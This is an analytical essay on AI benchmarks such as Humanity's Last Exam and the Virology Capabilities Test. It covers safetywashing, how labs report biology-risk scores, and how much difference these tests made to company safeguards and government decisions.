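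### Safetywashing

The Center for AI Safety had studied a closely related problem before HLE came out. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues asked whether benchmarks that researchers describe as safety tests measure anything beyond general ability. They define safetywashing as presenting an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks and several of his co-authors on the paper also organised HLE.

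Their method has three steps. They first collect many models' scores on ordinary capability tests, such as tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them on a common scale. They then use principal component analysis, a standard technique for summarising a table of numbers, to find the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation between models. This gives each model a single capability score. Finally, they calculate how closely the ranking of models on a safety benchmark matches their ranking by capability, using Spearman's rank correlation:

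$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s positions in the two rankings. This version of the formula assumes no ties. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means you can predict little about a model's safety score from its capability.

Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge. A company could improve on those tests just by building a bigger model. Other benchmarks correlated weakly or negatively with capability. More capable models generally looked less safe on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, because they knew more. Richard Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should aim at goals that are empirically separable from general capability.

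HLE accuracy fails this standard completely, but the organisers describe HLE as a measure of capability, so publishing a high score isn't safetywashing. It would be if a company presented the score as evidence that its model was safer. The paper still raises an awkward question about priorities, because a safety organisation put a lot of work into the kind of test that its own research had distinguished from tests of safety.

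HLE's calibration error looks like a better candidate for a safety measure, because a model that knows when it might be wrong is safer to rely on. *Safetywashing* found that RMS calibration error, the version HLE uses, was only weakly related to capability. On HLE itself the relationship is very strong. The *Nature* paper lists accuracy and calibration error for eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. If you rank them from worst to best on each measure, four models differ by one position and the other four don't differ at all. The squared differences add up to 4, so

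$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times4}{8\times63}\approx0.95.$$

This uses HLE accuracy in place of a broad capability score and covers only eight models, one of which, DeepSeek R1, took only the text-only questions. But we would expect this result, because when models are confident about almost everything and usually wrong, each extra correct answer narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. So a model could lower its calibration error on HLE without getting any better at recognising what it doesn't know.

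A higher score on VCT, by contrast, means more potential danger, so a developer can't make a model look safer by making it better at virology. But by that standard, VCT may still add little to more general tests. Five models ranked in the same order on VCT and on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and high-risk pathogens, which suggests that a capable model tends to do well on all of them. VCT is still useful for measuring how much a model knows about practical virology. Checking whether a developer has reduced the risk would require measuring refusals, the strength of the safeguards or the help that real users get.

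### When a risk test becomes a ranking

Reflection AI's November 2026 report on Beam shows how easily VCT can become a way to rank models. The company ran 13 open models on several biology tests, compared Beam's scores with those of other models and described which ones "led". Beam tied for third on VCT with 52%, and Reflection wrote that this placed it "among the highest-performing models" on this knowledge. The same wording would suit a coding benchmark, where a high score is good news.

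| Test | Beam's score | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 52% | Joint 3rd |
| High-risk pathogens (HPCT) | 61% | 1st |
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 48.5% | 8th |
| Rare expert knowledge (World Class Bio) | 37.9% | 8th |
| DNA design with software tools | 82.1% | 11th |
| Evading DNA suppliers' checks | 27.9% | 11th |

Beam's ranks make it look very uneven, but some of the differences in score are tiny. On HPCT, Beam beat GLM-5.2 by 61% to 60.7%. Each model answered 100 questions three times, so the gap is one answer out of 300. Reflection acknowledges that only one percentage point separated the top five models. Even so, the company could truthfully make the alarming claim that Beam is the best open model on dangerous pathogens.

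It didn't do so. The results are in the safety chapter, with limitations listed beside each one. The report's abstract promotes Beam's reasoning, low computing costs and tendency to refuse harmful requests. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. If developers compete on safety scores, these two rates are a better choice than VCT because they measure what a model will do, and a model can't score well on both by refusing everything.

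Reflection also had a legitimate reason to compare models, because its risk rating required it. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which in its policy means the model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. But as with Meta's similar argument for CWM, the comparison can't justify releasing the most capable open model, and on HPCT that was Beam. Reflection can fairly reply that a lead of one answer adds no meaningful risk, although many such leads could add up.

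A company can also use a VCT score to decide what safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 treats VCT as an evaluation for CB-1, the threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons. A company that uses the test this way has mixed incentives, since a high score may impress biologists but also strengthens the case for restricting the model.

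That tension is probably the main reason VCT hasn't become a selling point, and it may not last. OpenAI put a perfect score on ExploitBench at the top of its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Skill at exploiting software flaws is useful to criminals, but security teams want it too, so the score helps to sell the model. Biomedical laboratories could come to value high VCT scores in the same way, particularly as companies offer vetted scientists versions with fewer restrictions. SecureBio could reduce the temptation to advertise VCT scores by forbidding it in its licences, while still requiring companies to report the scores in system cards.

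### A leaderboard for easy questions

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, released on 24 November 2026, asks developers to compete on reliability instead of difficulty. Kelly and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks measure models' best performance and hide how often models fail at simple things. They collected examples of embarrassing AI mistakes from social media and used them to choose basic skills to test, such as simple arithmetic and following instructions.

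For each family of four related tasks, they compare a model's ceiling, which gives credit if the model succeeds at least once, with its floor, which requires it to succeed every time. Across 18 models, the gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Every model in their main comparison had a ceiling above 98%, so a ranking based on the ceiling would have treated them as nearly equal, but the weakest had a floor of only 18.6%.

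Kelly and colleagues want to steer development. They write that evaluations should help to "measure and raise" the floor. Raising the floor seems a better target for competition than another few points on HLE. A model that can reliably count mugs is more useful to almost everyone, and the improvement adds little to what an expert could already do with the model. But an agent that makes fewer mistakes is also more useful for a harmful task, and more reliable models could encourage companies to automate more of their own research.

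The new exam repeats some of HLE's methods. Each original question had to make at least one of five recent models fail at least once in four attempts, and reviewers selected for "shock value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd. The questions therefore overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, just as HLE's filter overstated how badly they did on hard ones. Kelly and colleagues launched the exam with a public leaderboard and a hackathon on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions. Google competes with the companies it is ranking. It has kept about 80% of the questions private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking most of the exam.

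## What did the tests change that would not have happened anyway?

A test's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the test. If a company adds a safeguard in May after seeing its model's score on a new test, but would have added the same safeguard in August anyway, the test's impact is only the three months of extra protection.

No one can know for certain what would have happened in 2025 without HLE and VCT, so the evidence is indirect. If a similar test already existed, people would probably have used it instead. Timing can rule out some claims, because a score can't influence a decision made before anyone saw the score. Companies and officials sometimes give their reasons in documents or interviews, which is more direct evidence, but they may mention a test only because it makes a good example. Test makers also have a motive to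 overstate their test's influence.

### The alternatives to HLE

Researchers had several hard tests before HLE. GPQA, released in November 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists correctly answered about 65% of the questions in their own fields, and skilled non-experts with web access about 34%, so GPQA had the human baseline that HLE lacks. Scale AI began ranking models on private questions in May 2024. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, and models of the time solved less than 2% of its problems. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, which suggests that the leading developers would have commissioned hard questions even without HLE.

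A month before HLE came out, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored about 88% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and about 25% on FrontierMath. GPQA was nearly saturated, while FrontierMath left plenty of room for improvement but covered only mathematics. HLE was very hard and broad, although weighted towards mathematics. It also had a memorable name, a large prize fund and almost a thousand contributors with a reason to talk about it. A technically similar test without these three things would probably have received much less attention.

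HLE's most useful addition was a single score that people outside the field could follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of the science that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, used it this way. The first figure in its October 2025 interim update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) shows HLE scores rising from less than 5% for models from early 2024 to about 26% for the best models of August 2025.

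The figure illustrated a conclusion that other evidence already supported. The same update describes gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a rise from 41% to over 60% on a set of real software problems. Without HLE, Bengio and colleagues would have needed a different first figure but would almost certainly have reached the same view of AI progress. Another figure might have been less misleading, because HLE's model filter had lowered some of the starting scores. The update cites FutureHouse's audit of the answer key, but only to support a general remark that evaluations have shortcomings.

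HLE also came up in the US Congress when Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, testified to a House subcommittee in December 2025. Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, wrote that HLE shows reasoning models do not yet outperform expert humans. HLE has no score for experts, so it can't show this. None of Pannu's recommendations depended on that claim, so the mistake probably did little harm.

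### What already existed in biology

Efforts to test leading AI models also predate VCT. Pannu noted that several leading AI companies voluntarily promised in 2023 to test their models for biosecurity risks. The UK government's AI Security Institute has evaluated leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*.

Before VCT, OpenAI ran its own study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), in which 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students did written tasks. Biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

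The ideas behind VCT were familiar at OpenAI 15 months before SecureBio published the test. OpenAI had listed help with troubleshooting laboratory procedures among the possible dangers, and its graders had given participants a separate mark for including tacit information. OpenAI also argued that a fixed set of questions can't fully measure the risk, because people adapt their prompts and correct a model's mistakes.

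| Date | Test or study | What it covers | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| From November 2023 | UK AI Security Institute's tests | Biology and chemistry, including laboratory work | Specialists with PhDs or similar experience |
| January 2024 | OpenAI's study | Written tasks, with and without GPT-4 | People using only the internet |
| March 2024 | WMDP | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | |
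| July 2024 | LAB-Bench | Practical research tasks, including faulty protocols | 79% for experts on the protocol questions |
| August 2024 | BioLP-bench | Mistakes in laboratory protocols | 38.4% for experts |
| April 2025 | VCT | Troubleshooting of virology experiments | 22.1% for virologists in their own specialties |

VCT's main addition was to combine realistic troubleshooting with a comparison of models and experts on questions matched to each expert's specialties. If a model outscores the experts, it is much harder to object that they were working outside their field.

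Some of the older tests were also too easy. GPT-4 had scored 82.2% on WMDP's biology questions, which left little room to separate better models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer gave useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks. A company that had relied only on the easier tests would have learned less and less from them.

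The strongest evidence that governments would have learned about this ability without VCT comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an expert baseline of 38% on the institute's own biology questions and says a model first passed the experts in 2024. The report also found that current models were up to 90% better than experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. On VCT, o3's score was 98% higher than the virologists' average. The two comparisons use different questions and marking, but they point to a similarly large lead.

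### xAI's safety framework

The best evidence of a direct effect comes from xAI. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that xAI had added new safeguards "as a result of the paper". Chow also described xAI's draft safety framework as a response to the VCT results, which the major companies had seen months before publication.

The draft itself (xAI, 2025) is more tentative. It is dated 10 February and applies only to models that were not yet in development. It lists refusal training and filters among the measures xAI "may potentially utilize". VCT is the first benchmark listed, with 15% as an example of a possible limit. The best models at the time scored 35.4%, so that limit would have been well below both their score and the virologists'.

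xAI meant the limit to apply to a model with its safeguards on. A model that could answer 40% of the questions would have had to refuse enough of them to bring its score down to 15%. If $r$ is the share of its correct answers that it withholds, then

$$0.40\,(1-r)=0.15,$$

which gives $r=0.625$. The model would have had to withhold more than three fifths of the correct answers it could give. This would have turned a test of ability into a test of refusals, and it was the closest xAI came to a fixed VCT cutoff.

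But xAI had another reason to publish a framework that week. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) came out the same month and also has thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Without VCT, xAI would probably still have published a draft with a section on biology, using the three other biology tests on its list.

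xAI (2025) dropped the 15% limit in the final version of August 2025. It kept VCT as a benchmark but made release depend on the model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. SecureBio helped develop the query test. It also worked with the US standards agency NIST and two other organisations to identify the steps towards a weapon where xAI should block help.

SecureBio therefore influenced xAI's safeguards, but mostly through this later work. The VCT results may have contributed indirectly by leading xAI to ask for SecureBio's advice. How much the framework achieved is also doubtful. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that it reduces risk very little and calls xAI's strategy against misuse disappointing.

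The other companies gave VCT less credit. OpenAI told Chow that it had released o3 and o4-mini with new biological safeguards, but it did not attribute them to VCT. It said the safeguards had caught 98.7% of unsafe biology conversations in a thousand-hour testing campaign. Anthropic had reported VCT results in its system cards but had not proposed specific measures in response. Google declined to comment.

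In June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of o3 to reach the high-risk level for biology in its own framework, as Fortune (2025) reported. VCT may have been part of the evidence for that expectation, but OpenAI had been building its own biology tests since at least January 2024.

### Did governments act on VCT?

VCT's most prominent official use is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition of that report. The main points of its section on biological and chemical risks include o3 outperforming 94% of virologists on the test. The report goes to governments around the world, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it.

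VCT was an illustration there, though an influential one. Bengio and colleagues attribute the stronger safeguards of 2025 to companies' own testing before release, and they make no policy recommendations. Their section also charts company results on several biology tests, and many of those results are close to or above expert level. Its general conclusion would have been the same without VCT, although some of the company results probably came from SecureBio's questions too. VCT's prominence isn't entirely independent of its makers, since three of VCT's authors, Hendrycks, Donoughe and Jasper Götting, were among the report's many informal reviewers.

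The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out in January 2025, before VCT. It cites the RAND and OpenAI studies that compared people using AI with people using the internet. Governments were therefore already getting evidence on AI and biological weapons, but that evidence came from weaker models and mostly pointed to small effects.

The UK AI Security Institute's report is different because it relied on the institute's own tests. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as a public summary of two years of government-led testing. VCT did not prompt that programme, which began well before SecureBio published the test.

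The December 2025 hearing in the United States was about AI and biotechnology in general. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, subcommittee chairman John Joyce said the government had to keep assessing whether its safeguards and reporting systems were adequate. Mueller and Donoughe report that VCT came up throughout the hearing.

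Pannu used VCT as background and made five recommendations. One was to give the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the resources to track language models and related systems with benchmarks and evaluations. VCT's results support that recommendation because they are an example of what such tracking can find. The other four were about specialised biological models, access to biological data, laboratory safety rules and gene synthesis, none of which VCT measures.

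VCT also has an entry in an incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* classifies the result as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. An AI system generated the summary and classification from press coverage, and the OECD warns that they don't represent its official views. The entry is therefore evidence of publicity, not of a government decision.

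That publicity came mostly in April 2025, when TIME published an exclusive and outlets such as eWeek followed with coverage of both the possible medical benefits and the fear of bioweapons. In TIME, Hendrycks said it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wanted the law to require evaluation of new models before release.

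Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all announced stronger precautions within the six months Hendrycks had specified, but they acted under safety policies they already had. Inglesby's proposal had less success in Washington, where Pannu told Congress eight months later that companies still had no federal legal duty to report their safety evaluations to CAISI.

Contracts are better evidence that SecureBio's work changed what governments did. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio won a biology research contract from CAISI and part of an EU AI Office contract for biological evaluations. VCT was SecureBio's best-known test, so it probably helped. But they are describing their own organisation's success, and they don't say that VCT was the deciding factor in either contract.

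### Were companies already on that road?

Researchers worried about AI risk may have brought expert-written questions about dangerous abilities into normal practice sooner than would otherwise have happened. All five major developers have used SecureBio's benchmarks, and companies used SecureBio's lists of dangerous topics to filter the training data of several leading models. A high score would have been easier for a company to dismiss if the company could compare its model only with non-specialists, or only on textbook facts.

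The other reading is that companies and governments would have tested models for biological risk without VCT. Before it existed, they had already made promises in 2023, set up a government testing institute and run a study with 100 people. By late 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Those policies required some biology test, and companies could afford to hire virologists to write one.

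The second reading fits the evidence better if the question is only about VCT, but it underestimates how many of the alternatives came from the same community. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI had also led the work on WMDP. SecureBio's staff would probably have built another biology test if VCT had never existed, and companies might have used that one. Without the whole community, however, companies would have had far fewer outside tests to choose from, so the researchers as a group made a larger difference than any one of their tests.

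### How much difference did each test make?

HLE probably gave the public a broad, very hard academic test about six months earlier than it would otherwise have had one. GPQA was obviously saturated by the end of 2024, and an AI company could easily have funded $500,000 in prizes for a similar test. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 18 months, because a rival test might have appeared quickly but failed to become the common reference point.

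The chance that HLE changed a major government or safety decision seems low, perhaps under 5%, because officials did not treat it as a reason for action in any of the uses described here. This estimate would be too low if officials concluded from private conversations about HLE scores that AI was advancing faster than they had thought. It excludes any effect on companies' spending, for which there is even less evidence.

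VCT was harder to replace, because its makers had to recruit dozens of virologists and handle dangerous subject matter. One way to estimate its effect on testing practice is to assign probabilities to how long an equivalent test would have taken to arrive. Suppose there was a 30% chance of one at about the same time, a 50% chance of one a year later and a 20% chance of one two years later. The expected delay is then

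$$0.3\times0+0.5\times12+0.2\times24=10.8\text{ months}.$$

These probabilities are judgements. The earlier work at OpenAI and the UK institute suggests that a replacement could have come quickly, but the lack of a published test with matched experts before 2025 suggests a longer delay. Any estimate from three to 18 months would be reasonable.

VCT probably affected public knowledge for a shorter time. The UK institute published its troubleshooting results on 18 December 2025, about eight months after VCT. Without VCT, the more general finding that models could match biology experts would still have come out within weeks, because Justen compared models with experts on several other tests in May 2025.

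VCT probably did not determine whether the leading companies added stronger safeguards in 2025. Suppose a company runs five tests, including VCT, and adds safeguards if any of them fails to rule out danger. If VCT fails to rule it out, that result changes the decision only if the other four tests all rule it out. If each has a 40% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is $0.4^4$, or about 3%. Real test results tend to be correlated and companies weigh them by judgement, so the true figure could be several times higher.

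A reasonable estimate is a 5% to 10% chance that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have left out a major biological safeguard in 2025 without VCT. The chance that xAI would have had a noticeably weaker policy is higher, perhaps one in three, because it had less biology testing of its own to rely on and took direct advice from SecureBio. Internal records from early 2025, when companies first saw the VCT results, could change any of these estimates a lot.
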